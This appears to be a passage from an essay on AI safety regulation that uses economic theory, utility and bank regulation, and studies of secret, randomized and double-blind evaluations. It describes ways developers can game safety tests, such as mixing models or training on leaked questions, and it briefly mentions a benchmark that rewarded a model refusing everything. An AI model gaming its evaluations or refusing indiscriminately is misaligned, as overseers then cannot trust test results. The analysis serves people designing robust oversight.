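The company has not improved either model. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* shows when a regulator can prevent this kind of evasion. The paper considers a regulator that charges providers an entry fee and offers them licences. A licence sets how much a provider may charge for its service, based on the service's test results. A provider that expects to earn less than the fee stays out of the market.

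The regulator wants every compliant provider to enter and every non-compliant one to stay out. It judges each provider by its evidence distribution, the probabilities of the different test results its service would produce. The paper proves that licences can achieve this outcome if and only if the distributions that break the rule form a closed and convex set. In a convex set, any mixture of two members is also a member. A closed set includes its boundary, so a provider exactly on the pass mark must count as failing, which matters little in practice.

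One half of the proof uses the fact that, under any licence, a random mixture of two models earns the average of what the two would earn separately, weighted by how often the service uses each. If neither model can earn back the fee, the mixture can't either. The set of services that stay out is therefore convex, whatever licences the regulator offers. If the rule counts the mixture as compliant but neither model as compliant on its own, the regulator must either exclude a compliant service or admit a non-compliant one.

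The other half uses a flat boundary, which can separate any compliant provider from the non-compliant set if that set is closed and convex. The regulator can turn this boundary into a licence that is profitable for the compliant provider but not for any non-compliant one.

Checklists usually do not meet the condition. A provider is non-compliant if it fails any item, so the non-compliant set is the union of the sets of providers that fail each item. A union of sets is typically not convex, even if each set is.

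Three banned distributions over three possible results illustrate the problem. Each assigns 30% to a different result and 35% to each of the other two, so mixing them equally gives every result a probability of one third. A regulator that compared the mixture with each banned distribution separately granted it a licence, while a regulator that also banned every mixture of the three did not grant one.

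Banning every mixture would also exclude some single models that meet the existing marks. In the Chinese example, the ban would require the average of two rates, correct refusals and correct answers to harmless questions (where any answer other than a refusal counts as correct), to exceed 97.5%. Any service above that average would also meet both existing marks. But a single model that got 96% right on both sets would meet the existing marks and fail the new one.

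The regulator could instead set a less demanding pass mark for a weighted average of the measures. A developer couldn't pass by mixing models that each fail, but it could use a strong result in one area to make up for a weak one in another, which would bring back the incentive to specialise.

The licences worked in an experiment on telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary model often relied on the background and could not earn back its entry fee of 15. A model trained to do well on its worst group of pictures earned the maximum of 250, mainly because of hard cases such as waterbirds on land.

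How much mixing matters depends on the harm. If a regulator cares only about the average number of bad answers, the mixed service is as good as a single model with the same rates. It is worse if the company assigns each customer permanently to one model, because some customers then always get the permissive one. The theorem assumes the regulator sees only the service's outputs. A regulator with inside access could require every model behind the service to pass separately, which would prevent the evasion without raising the pass mark for honest developers.

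### Requiring inputs

A regulator may be able to measure the resources that go into safety work even when it can't measure the results. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite an argument by Greenwald and Stiglitz for subsidising home fire extinguishers. Homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent or fight fires, and a subsidy helps even if nobody can measure how careful they are. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to devote a minimum share of staff time or computing power to safety research that tests don't measure.

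Such a requirement could raise safety substantially in the earlier worked example, where the two kinds of safety work competed. There, a reward of 1.5 left safety at 4, the same as with no reward. If the developer must also do at least two units of unmeasured work, it does 3.5 units of measured work and safety rises to 7. A reward of 3 reduced safety to zero without the requirement, but raises it to 10 with the requirement. Input requirements may therefore be most useful when combined with strong rewards for scores.

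Such requirements are also easy to game. Without one, the developer in the example would do four units of measured work and one of unmeasured work at a reward of 1.5. By relabelling one unit of test preparation as open-ended research, it could meet the requirement on paper without changing the work it does. A real company could also assign its weakest researchers to the required work, or count projects that mainly improve its products. For instance, making a model follow instructions more reliably is plausibly alignment research, but it also helps sales.

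Computing power is probably easier to audit than staff time, because machines keep logs. But a regulator can't tell from a log whether an experiment was worth running. The regulator would also need to check how much computing power is used, not just how much is budgeted, since OpenAI promised computing power to its long-term risk team and didn't keep that promise.

A complete ban may be easier to enforce than a quota. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of offices that forbid personal phone calls, since a limit of 2% of working hours would be much harder to police. A regulator could forbid a developer to move certain researchers onto test preparation or product launches. Managers might evade the ban by choosing researchers they didn't need as the ones it covers, or by asking those researchers for help informally. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard such rigid rules as a sensible response to poor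 measurement, and find that a principal should relax them as measurement improves.

### Separating measurable from unmeasurable tasks

A principal can also give the two kinds of work to different agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider how to divide many small tasks between two workers with identical abilities. They find that the workers should never share a task, and that one should get the tasks easiest to measure while the other gets the hardest. The principal can then offer strong rewards for the measurable tasks, because the worker who earns them has no unmeasured work to neglect.

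Some tasks can't be separated. For example, a factory worker paid per item may always be able to work faster by taking less care.

*Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda 2011) summarises several other theories of job design, which give different advice. One recommends separating tasks that conflict. Another recommends grouping tasks that need similar skills, so that results reveal more about a worker's talent. In AI safety, the second theory might favour putting test design and open-ended research in the same job, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom would separate them. Corts (2007) argues for teams with joint accountability when the multitask problem is severe or the extra risk is not too costly. A large AI company can probably bear such risk more easily than an individual worker, so Corts's argument may favour making the whole company responsible for both kinds of work.

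Separating teams inside a company won't help much if its managers can move people and money between them. The regulator's rewards go to the company, so the managers still have a reason to favour the team that raises scores. They could borrow researchers from the other team before a release, or promote only those who helped with the tests. An independently controlled budget would make this harder, but managers could still influence researchers' careers.

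Dividing the work between separate organisations comes closer to the model. Developers could be responsible for the tested work while a public institute looked for unfamiliar failures. A developer couldn't reassign the institute's staff, but it could hire them away or give the institute late and limited access to its models. It might also cut its own open-ended research because the institute was doing some. No institute could take over a developer's security culture or decide on its behalf to delay a release.

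## Weaker incentives and the experience of utility regulation

A regulator that can't balance its rewards across every kind of safety work can weaken them all, so that a company gains less by neglecting unmeasured work to improve measured results. Regulators of electricity, water and telephone companies have faced this choice for decades. They can usually measure a company's costs well but the quality of its service less well.

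### The share of each saved dollar

A company that owns the only power lines in a region could charge very high prices, so the regulator limits its revenue. Joskow (2014), in *Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice*, writes the limit as

R = a + (1 − b)C

where R is the revenue the company may collect, C is its actual cost, a is a fixed sum and b is a number from 0 to 1. Profit is R − C, or a − bC, so b is the share of each saved dollar that the company keeps.

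A pure price cap sets b at 1, and pure cost-of-service regulation sets both a and b at 0. If a company cuts its costs from $100 million to $90 million, it keeps all $10 million under the cap and nothing under cost-of-service regulation. With b at 0.4, it keeps $4 million.

Managers have little reason to economise when customers cover every cost. Under a cap they have a strong reason, but the regulator doesn't know how cheaply the company could operate. It has to set the cap high enough for a company with unavoidably high costs, so a company whose unavoidable costs are low makes large profits. The best value of b usually lies between these extremes.

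Actual price caps lie between them too. British regulators reset their caps about every five years to match each company's current costs. At an interest rate of 5%, a company that makes a permanent saving at the start of the period keeps about 22% of the saving's total value, and one that waits until the final year keeps about 5%. Joskow reports that British companies cut costs hardest in the early years of each period.

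A regulator can also let the company choose among incentive schemes. For 2005–06, the British energy regulator Ofgem offered the grid operator in England and Wales three schemes. One let the operator keep 60% of any saving below a cost target of £480 million, another 40% below £500 million, and the last 25% below £515 million. An operator that expected costs under £440 million would earn most from the 60% scheme, so Ofgem could learn something about the operator's expected costs from its choice. The operator chose the 40% scheme after some adjustment to the targets.

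### Why hidden quality favours a smaller share

Skipping maintenance also saves money, and the company gains more from skipping it when b is high. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). If the regulator can't verify quality and customers discover it only after they buy, caring more about quality is a reason to weaken the incentive to cut costs.

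In a simple example, managers can save an amount e by working harder, at a personal cost of ½e². Providing q units of quality costs the company ½q². Customers value each unit at 2, but the company gains only 0.5 from it, through its reputation. If the company bears a share b of all its costs, it chooses e = b and q = 0.5/b.

| Company's share b | Net gain from cost cutting | Quality provided | Net gain from quality | Total |
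|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | −2.5 | −2.4 |

It is best for the company to bear about a quarter of the cost. If it bears only a tenth, it provides far more quality than is worth paying for, because customers bear the other nine-tenths.

The argument fails when the company has its own reasons to provide quality. Customers who can judge quality before they buy will go elsewhere if it falls, and a company that relies on repeat business may maintain quality to protect its reputation. If the company in the example gained the full 2 from each unit of quality, a pure price cap would give the best total, 2.5. A regulator that could measure quality would get the same result by paying the company an extra 1.5 per unit.

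The effect of weaker incentives also depends on which costs the regulator covers. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* points out that American utilities under traditional regulation earn profit on capital investment but not on operating expenses such as tree trimming. Weak cost incentives may therefore lead utilities to buy new equipment without improving upkeep.

### What happened to electricity and telephone service

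Evidence from American electricity distribution fits the theory fairly well. Brown and Sappington (2023), in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, describe a 2010 study by Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka, who found that power cuts lasted longer under incentive regulation between 1993 and 1999, except where the regulator had also set explicit penalties for poor service.

*The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper by Malla, compares 62 American utilities from 1998 to 2011. Customers of utilities with enforceable quality standards lost power for an average of 108 minutes a year, compared with 144 for customers of the others. But after Malla controlled for differences such as customer density and the share of lines underground, standards were associated with outages just under 4% shorter and no clear difference in how often they occurred.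 Utilities with standards also spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, which suggests that the standards protected work that companies might otherwise have cut.

The evidence from utility regulation is mixed. Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, in *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services*, found that outages became shorter and less frequent at 143 Latin American and Caribbean distributors after regulators introduced financial incentives for quality. Joskow reports that interruptions in Britain fell after privatisation and the introduction of price caps in 1990. *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)*, published in Public Utilities Fortnightly in 2009, describes a decline in reliability over ten years of incentive regulation. Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004) found that American telephone companies under incentive regulation provided better service on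 some measures and worse service on others.

Price caps thus don't always damage quality, and when the regulator can measure quality, a direct penalty seems to prevent much of the damage. Minutes without power are easy to count, but most of the safety work that alignment scores miss has no such measure.

Utility regulators face one problem closer to catastrophic AI risk, that of preparing a network for hurricanes, wildfires and attacks. Brown and Sappington explain that a fine equal to the full cost of a widespread failure would often bankrupt the company. Regulators therefore tend to order specific protective investments, such as burying cables, and let the company recover the cost.

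### Water in England and Wales

Water companies in England and Wales have operated under price caps since privatisation in 1989. Much of their network is underground, where neglect can stay hidden for years.

In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, led by the former Bank of England deputy governor Jon Cunliffe, recommended rebuilding the regulatory system. Days earlier, the Environment Agency had reported that serious pollution incidents rose 60% between 2023 and 2024, a figure also given in Cedrec's *Ofwat to be abolished* (2025). CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* (2025) reports that the Commission wanted companies to map their pipes, treatment works and pumping stations and assess their condition. If regulators still have to ask for this 36 years after privatisation, they have probably been setting prices without knowing how much maintenance companies were putting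 off.

The Commission would keep periodic price reviews but give each company its own supervisory team, which would help set its prices and performance targets (Oxera, 2025). The government accepted five of the 88 recommendations on the day of publication. It confirmed that a single new regulator would replace Ofwat, the economic regulator, and promised a white paper and a bill. Gill and Haile of the Institute for Government, a think tank, called the plan ambitious and thought it would be hard to carry out.

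The water industry's troubles are weaker evidence against price caps than the American outage studies are, because several regulators shared responsibility for the companies and recorded pollution can rise with bad weather or closer inspection. They are more useful as an example of how long unmeasured work can deteriorate while regulators concentrate on prices and targets.

### What weak cost incentives cost

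A regulator that abandons strong incentives also loses their benefits. Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Section II. Incentive regulation* (2013) notes that cost-of-service regulation encourages companies to inflate their costs and invest too much or too little in plant. Regulators respond by auditing companies and by delaying price changes, which lets a company keep its savings for a while.

The English grid operator's spending on running the system shows how large the waste can be. At first, no scheme rewarded it for controlling these costs, and they rose from about $75 million in 1990–91 to almost $400 million in 1993–94. Ofgem's predecessor introduced an incentive scheme in 1994, and by 1999–2000 the costs had fallen to about $25 million. Joskow cautions that it is hard to say what would have happened without the scheme, since power stations were opening and closing across the network.

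Weak incentives may also slow innovation, because a company that must pass on every saving gains little by finding a better method. Brown and Sappington cite a comparison in which British electricity distributors, under price caps, increased their productivity faster than Japanese ones under cost-of-service regulation between 1985 and 1998. Privatisation may explain some of that difference.

Similarly, if an AI regulator gave developers credit for whatever they spent on safety, developers would have little reason to look for cheaper or better tests.

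### The market's reward for capability

A utility regulator can reduce the main financial incentive its companies face, because it controls their revenue. An AI regulator can't do this, because customers and investors pay developers for more capable systems, and a developer that releases one late may lose business to a rival. A developer under a weak safety rule therefore still has a better-paid task to turn to, unlike the home contractor on a fixed wage.

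We can add this pressure to the earlier example, in which safety was the product of measured and unmeasured work. Capability work now competes with each kind of safety work, just as the two kinds compete with each other. The developer still values a unit of either kind of safety work at 3, and the market pays 4 for a unit of capability work.

| Situation | Capability work | Measured safety work | Unmeasured safety work | Safety |
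|---|---|---|---|---|
| No market reward for capability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Market reward of 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Market reward, plus the best reward for scores (0.67) | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Market reward, with capability work limited to 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| The same limit, plus the best reward for scores (0.56) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 2.53 |

The market's reward reduces safety from 4 to 1 before any regulator acts. Rewarding developers for their scores recovers little of this loss, because half the work it displaces is unmeasured safety work. Limiting capability work increases both kinds of safety work without the regulator measuring either.

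Weakening the safety rule is still right in one respect, because a reward of 2 for scores would end all unmeasured work and reduce safety to zero, which is worse than having no rule. But a weak rule is at best a partial remedy when market incentives draw developers' effort elsewhere.

### Restricting the competing activity

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for banning personal calls at work helps show when such limits are justified. In their model, the employer can forbid an activity but can't ration it, and the employee divides any remaining time between the job and the permitted activities.

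Suppose an hour of work is worth $10 to the employer. A private activity is worth $12 an hour to the employee at first, and its hourly value falls by $2 with each hour spent on it. If the job pays only $4 for an extra hour of work, the employee spends four hours on the activity. Those hours are worth $32 to the employee and cost the employer $40 of work, so a ban would be better for the two together. If the job pays $9, the employee spends only an hour and a half on the activity, which is worth $15.75 and costs $15, so the employer should allow it.

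When a job is hard to measure, the employer has to keep the reward for it low, as in the first case. For AI, the harder safety work is to measure, the stronger the case for limiting the activities that compete with it. A regulator might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require a minimum wait between finishing a model and releasing it. Both are easier to check than a company's security culture.

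The analogy has serious weaknesses. An employee's private business is a sideline, but capability is what an AI developer sells, and its customers may benefit from it a great deal. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee barred from private business spends the freed time on the job. A developer barred from training a larger model could instead dismiss staff or have them sell its existing model. It would also earn less, which might shrink its safety budget. A cap on training might even hold back safety research that depends on better models.

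Developers could also evade some limits. A rule about release dates wouldn't stop a company from using a new model internally, and a national rule wouldn't bind foreign rivals.

The model therefore supports some restriction but does not establish how much. The case seems strongest for a short compulsory interval before release, when the same few specialists have to run the tests and investigate anything unexpected. Justifying a long halt would require evidence that developers would use the time for safety, and that the safety gained would outweigh the benefits people had to go without.

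### Standards along the supply chain

Competition can increase investment in safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, firms that build products on another company's model pay for accidents such as rude or unqualified advice. A safer product lowers a firm's costs and helps it win customers from its competitors. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

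The company that supplies the underlying model may invest too little in safety because its fees don't fully reflect the value of that work to others. Competition is likely to encourage safety where failures hurt the firm or its customers, but to do much less to prevent harm to outsiders.

In the earlier example from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a weak standard for the specialist alone made the product slightly less safe. The same model shows how strong standards for both companies can help. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds to the product, and revenue rises with the product's final safety level. The table shows three cases, assuming the two companies share the revenue equally.

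| Minimum safety standard | General-purpose company's contribution | Final safety | General-purpose company's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the general-purpose company and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak standard leaves the specialist with almost no profit. Strong standards on both companies double safety and leave each earning more than it did without regulation. Neither would provide that much safety on its own, because it would bear the whole cost of the extra safety and receive half the revenue, but the standards commit both to providing it.

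The rise in profits depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid only for capability, both companies would probably oppose the strong standards. The result supports regulating general-purpose developers as well as their customers, but it doesn't justify high pass marks on poor tests, because it also depends on the regulator being able to observe safety itself.

### What developers do when nothing depends on the result

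Under the weakest incentives, an evaluator publishes a finding and the developer faces no legal consequence. A developer with a strong motive of its own would respond anyway.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh and two colleagues looked for such responses. They collected 1,120 findings about leading AI models from 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

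Policymakers also made little use of the adverse findings. The researchers could track the policy response to 211 of them and found that 40 were used in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies ignored a finding, because a company might fix a problem without announcing it or fix it in the next model without crediting the evaluator. It may also have legal reasons not to admit a fault. Even so, if companies had strong motives of their own to fix problems and wanted to show it, one would expect more public responses.

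AI developers' written commitments are also weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the safety frameworks of twelve developers and found many of the promises too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could evidently promise much more by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

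Utility regulation suggests an intermediate step. A regulator could require a developer to answer each serious finding within a fixed time, by saying what it had changed or why it had changed nothing, and to let the evaluator check. The Belfer Center researchers favour formal arrangements of this kind, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. The developer would be fined only for failing to answer, so it would have little reason to train for the test. It could still answer with empty paperwork, and the regulator's staff would have to judge whether the answers were adequate.

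## Secret and randomized tests

A regulator can also keep the stakes high but hide what it will test, so that developers have to prepare for anything that might come up. Most exams work this way, and so do speed checks when drivers don't know where the police are. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the example of speeding to analyse when secrecy works better than announcing the test.

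### Secrecy needs high stakes

Suppose a regulator can test only 10 of 100 safety topics. Preparing for a topic costs the developer 1 unit, and the developer pays a penalty for each tested topic it fails. If the regulator announces the 10 topics, the developer ignores the other 90 and prepares for the 10 if the penalty is above 1 unit. If the regulator picks the topics at random and keeps them secret, each has a 10% chance of being tested, so preparing for it is worthwhile only if the penalty is above 10 units.

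| Penalty per failed topic | Topics prepared if the regulator announces them | Topics prepared if it keeps them secret |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

Secrecy has no effect until the penalty reaches 10, and above that it is fully effective. More testing lowers this threshold. A penalty of 3.4 would be enough if the regulator could test 30 topics.

Some topics take more effort to prepare for than others. With a penalty equivalent to 20 units of effort, a developer facing a secret test prepares only for topics that take less than 2 units, but it would prepare for an announced topic that takes up to 20. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated where acting is hard, so pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the test requires. An AI regulator could announce a few essential topics that are hard to prepare for and keep the rest of the test secret,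 or announce more of the test to developers that do little safety work.

Secret tests rely on high penalties, and in the multitask model such strong incentives can draw effort away from unmeasured work. Suppose the developer's safety team can do 110 units of work. The announced test takes 10 units and leaves 100 for other safety work, while the secret test takes 100 and leaves 10. The secret test gets the team to do more of the work on the regulator's list, but security culture and research on unfamiliar failures, which aren't on the list, may suffer more than they would under an announced test. High penalties are therefore easier to justify when the list covers most of what matters than when it consists of 100 kinds of harmful question.

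A modest fine would not be enough to make a developer prepare thoroughly for a topic that might not be tested. If a topic has a 10% chance of being tested and the fine for failing is $1 million, the expected fine is $100,000, so the developer has no financial reason to spend more than that on the topic.

### Random inspections

Regulators can also inspect companies at random. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, model an agent that can skip a costly safety step. The agent loses its payment if an accident follows or an inspector finds out. Regulators don't usually pay developers, but they could take away the right to sell a model instead.

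Suppose that right is worth 1,000, the safety step costs 50, and skipping it leads to an accident 1% of the time. Without inspections, skipping the step saves 50 and costs only 10 on average, so the developer skips it. An inspection probability of just over 4% is enough to make the developer take the step. If the step costs 100, the probability has to be about 9%.

Fallah and Jordan find that the principal should inspect less and pay more when inspections become more expensive. When the safety step becomes more expensive, the payment should also rise, but the best inspection rate can go up or down because the larger payment gives the agent more to lose.

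They also find that a principal with a limited budget may skip many of the agents that are expensive to inspect and concentrate on the cheap ones. A developer could therefore benefit from making itself expensive to inspect, for instance by giving inspectors slow or partial access. Charging developers for their own inspections would reduce this advantage.

The model assumes that an inspection always reveals whether the agent took the safety step. This is realistic for checking whether a company has installed a particular security control, but much less so for judging whether its engineers feel able to report mistakes.

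### Hiding how much each measure counts

Another option is to publish every measure but not its weight. Hiding part of a test is an old idea. Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the exam would cover. American law schools gamed the published formula behind the U.S. News rankings, partly by creating jobs for their own graduates, and in 2010 the magazine signalled that it would reveal less about its methods.

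*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses a principal who promises to choose at random between two sets of weights after the agent has done the work. Suppose a developer has ten researchers, who can each add 10 points in an area the developer finds easy or 8 in one it finds hard. A coin toss decides which area earns 3 per point and which earns 1.

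If all ten work in the easy area, the developer earns either 300 or 100, an average of 200. If five work in each area, it earns either 190 or 170, an average of 180. A developer that dislikes risk may still prefer the even split. A developer with the opposite strengths may also prefer it, as with a reward for joint success.

Hidden weights expose the agent to more risk than a published scheme that produces the same total effort. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published scheme is better if the agent has no private knowledge of its strengths, if it isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the principal doesn't need balanced effort enough. Secrecy works best when the agent only slightly prefers one task. If each researcher in the example added only 4 points in the hard area, an even split would reduce average earnings from 200 to 140, and fewer developers would split their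 researchers evenly.

A fine may not worry a large AI company enough to make it balance its work in this way, though the threat of losing access to a market probably would. Frequent tests could also weaken the effect, because if the regulator tossed a new coin every month, good and bad luck would mostly cancel out over a year.

### Testing for failures the regulator doesn't know about

In the example with 100 topics, the regulator knows the whole list. In practice, developers may know about failures that no regulator has thought of. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) examines whether secrecy can lead developers to work on those failures too.

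An evaluator who doesn't know every task that matters can't guarantee the best model by publishing a fixed set of tests. The proof adds one missing task and makes it so important that society would be better off with a model the published tests don't favour. This is a worst case, and published tests can still work well if the missing tasks require the same skills as the published ones.

Truong and colleagues then consider an evaluator who draws a single task from a private collection after the developer has finished its model. The developer doesn't know what the collection contains, so it prepares for everything it thinks might be there. If it overestimates what the evaluator knows, it will work on problems the evaluator has never heard of. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most

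4B × TV(μ, π)

where μ is how much each task really matters and π is how likely the developer thinks each task is to come up. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the differences between the two. B is the most that performance on any task can vary from one model to another.

For example, suppose two tasks matter equally, but the developer thinks one has a 60% chance of coming up and the other 40%. The distance is 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4B. If the developer expects 75% and 25%, the upper limit is B, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed B anyway. The guarantee is useful only if developers' expectations are already close to what matters to society. A developer also has no reason to look for failures it hasn't thought of, because its expectations include only tasks it knows about.

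### How private tests leak, and the remedy

A score from one task depends mostly on luck. Using more tasks makes the score more reliable, but if the evaluator reveals them, the developer learns more about the collection they came from.

Truong and colleagues calculate how quickly this weakens their guarantee for a developer that starts with accurate expectations. If it sees k tasks in each of t rounds, and N tasks matter in total, the loss is at most

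4B × kt/(kt + N)

This limit reaches B, and so becomes uninformative, once the number of tasks the developer has seen equals a third of the total. With 400 tasks, that takes 14 rounds at ten tasks a round or 134 rounds at one. After that, the actual loss might still be much smaller than B, but the theory no longer guarantees it.

The proposed remedy is for the evaluator to keep changing which subjects its collection covers. In each round, it uses incident reports or audits to find a subject it has tested too little, then shifts a share of the test towards that subject. If the share is 10%, the part of the limit that comes from the original bias falls to about 12% of its starting value after 20 rounds. Some error remains because the evaluator won't always identify the right gaps. New questions on the same subjects are not enough, because a developer that knows the subjects can still specialise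 in them.

Truong and colleagues also ran an experiment based on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They used 48 AI models' answers to estimate how much each question depended on each of eight underlying skills. They then simulated a developer dividing a fixed capacity among those skills and an evaluator that knew only 90 of 400 tasks, covering four skills.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the simulated developer concentrated on the skills they covered, however many tasks there were. With private tests, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best possible result. Over 200 rounds, society's loss kept growing if the evaluator never changed which skills it covered, but peaked and then fell if the coverage changed.

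The experiment uses realistic questions but assumes that developers respond as the theory predicts, so it isn't evidence of how companies would behave. Keeping the tests up to date may also be hard. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, Stanford's collection of AI benchmarks, added only about 20 in five years, while researchers produced hundreds a year.

### When a private test has its own distortions

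A simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, October 2026) gives a less favourable picture of private tests. It models six AI developers competing for 51 groups of customers over 40 rounds, while investors, a regulator and the media respond to events. Language models made the strategic decisions for the developers, investors and regulator in some runs, and fixed rules determined those decisions in others.

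For each of 13 benchmarks, Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a developer's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best matched that benchmark. Replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap on ten benchmarks and widened it on the other three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. Those three gaps widened in all ten runs with language models.

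In the simulation, the private tests weighted abilities slightly differently from the public ones, with an angle of about 32 degrees between the two sets of weights. For example, the public clinical test mainly rewarded medical knowledge, while the private version gave more weight to general reasoning, which the developers were already good at. Scores rose, but the models were no more useful to doctors. When the private tests used the same weights as the public ones, there was no consistent pattern.

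Most of these changes came from scoring the same abilities differently. In the runs with fixed rules, the different scoring accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gaps, and the developers' abilities showed no clear change on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about whether secrecy makes developers work more broadly. It is better evidence that a private test can be badly weighted and that outsiders would find this hard to notice.

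### Secret models in bank stress tests

Banking has the most relevant experience of secret tests. Every year the US Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital each bank must hold as a cushion against losses. For most of the tests' history, the Fed published the recession scenario but only partly described its loss models.

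*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses whether a regulator should reveal the models it uses to stress-test banks. A bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how the risky asset would do in a crisis, while the regulator has only a model's imperfect prediction. The safe asset always passes the test, and the risky one passes if the prediction is good enough.

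If the regulator reveals the prediction, the bank buys any risky asset that will pass, including those it knows are bad. Secrecy makes the bank more cautious. Suppose it earns 1 if it passes with a risky asset and loses 3 if it fails, so it buys only if it has at least a 75% chance of passing. If good assets pass 70% of the time and bad ones 30%, the bank buys neither, so secrecy prevents gaming but also prevents useful investment.

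The regulator can correct this by making the test easier. If good assets now pass 85% of the time and bad ones 50%, the bank buys only the good ones. Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy is always better than full disclosure when the regulator can freely adjust the pass mark. Telling banks something about the prediction can be better still, particularly when they are very keen to take risks. But full disclosure can be better than secrecy if banks differ greatly and the regulator must use the same pass mark for all.

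AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a product that might fail a safety test. A secret test could discourage useful releases as well as dangerous ones. Lowering the pass mark would help, but a mark that suits a company with hundreds of safety researchers may not suit a small one, so the regulator might need to set different marks for different companies.

### The Federal Reserve changes course

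The Fed has recently moved towards disclosure. In December 2024 it said it planned to make the tests more transparent, and banking groups sued it that month. The groups complained that opaque models produced volatile results (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to propose publishing the models for the first time, according to GRIP's *Fed votes to publish supervisory stress test models*.

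The board approved the final rules by the same margin on 30 September 2026. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reports that the Fed will seek public comment on the scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to halve yearly swings in capital requirements, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

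One argument for disclosing the stress test models is that it would help banks plan. The Federal Reserve Board's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argues that banks would better understand how much capital each line of business requires, which could help them lend more. Banking groups also expect public comments to make the tests more accurate.

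In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, argued against disclosing the models, warning that banks would adjust their holdings to suit them and take risks the models measured badly. Leitner and Williams add that disclosure could lead banks to hold similar assets, so that more of them would get into trouble together. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the final rules, said they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient.

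Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets, thinks the Fed shouldn't use its stress tests, which he calls increasingly hollow, to set capital requirements. He would use them to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Nobody can yet tell whether banks will game the published models. All the large banks passed in 2026, but they had done so before, so that result isn't evidence of gaming.

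The case for secret tests is probably stronger in AI than in banking. A bank has to rearrange real loans and investments to exploit a published stress-test model, whereas a developer can train an AI model on published questions fairly cheaply. Several developers that train for the same test might also all neglect the same danger.

### Due process

A secret test can still be unfair to a developer. The Chinese company that failed its first official test without learning why had to guess what to change. If a regulator can keep a model off the market, the developer should be able to find out roughly what went wrong and challenge a mistaken result.

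Public scrutiny also improves tests. Because outside researchers had access to the R-Judge benchmark, they could discover that it gave a good score to a model that called everything unsafe. The same flaw in a secret test might last for years and determine who gets a licence.

A regulator could reduce these problems by publishing its marking rules and pass marks, releasing questions it no longer uses, and letting an independent body check the current ones. A developer that appealed could take a test with different questions. But each of these steps would reveal something. Developers could use even a list of subjects to work out what they could safely neglect, so a regulator has to give up some secrecy to make its decisions fair.

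### Blind testing and leaks through evaluators

Secrecy is also hard to maintain during the test. In the earlier example with a penalty of 20, a developer that learned the ten topics in advance could prepare for those alone and save 90 units of work. Evaluators usually send their questions to a model running on the developer's computers, so the developer could record the questions. Evaluators can avoid this by running the model themselves, but then the developer has to trust them with its weights.

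Google DeepMind tried a way around this in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model and the test together in a sealed computing environment. Cryptographic checks let each side verify that the other couldn't see its secrets.

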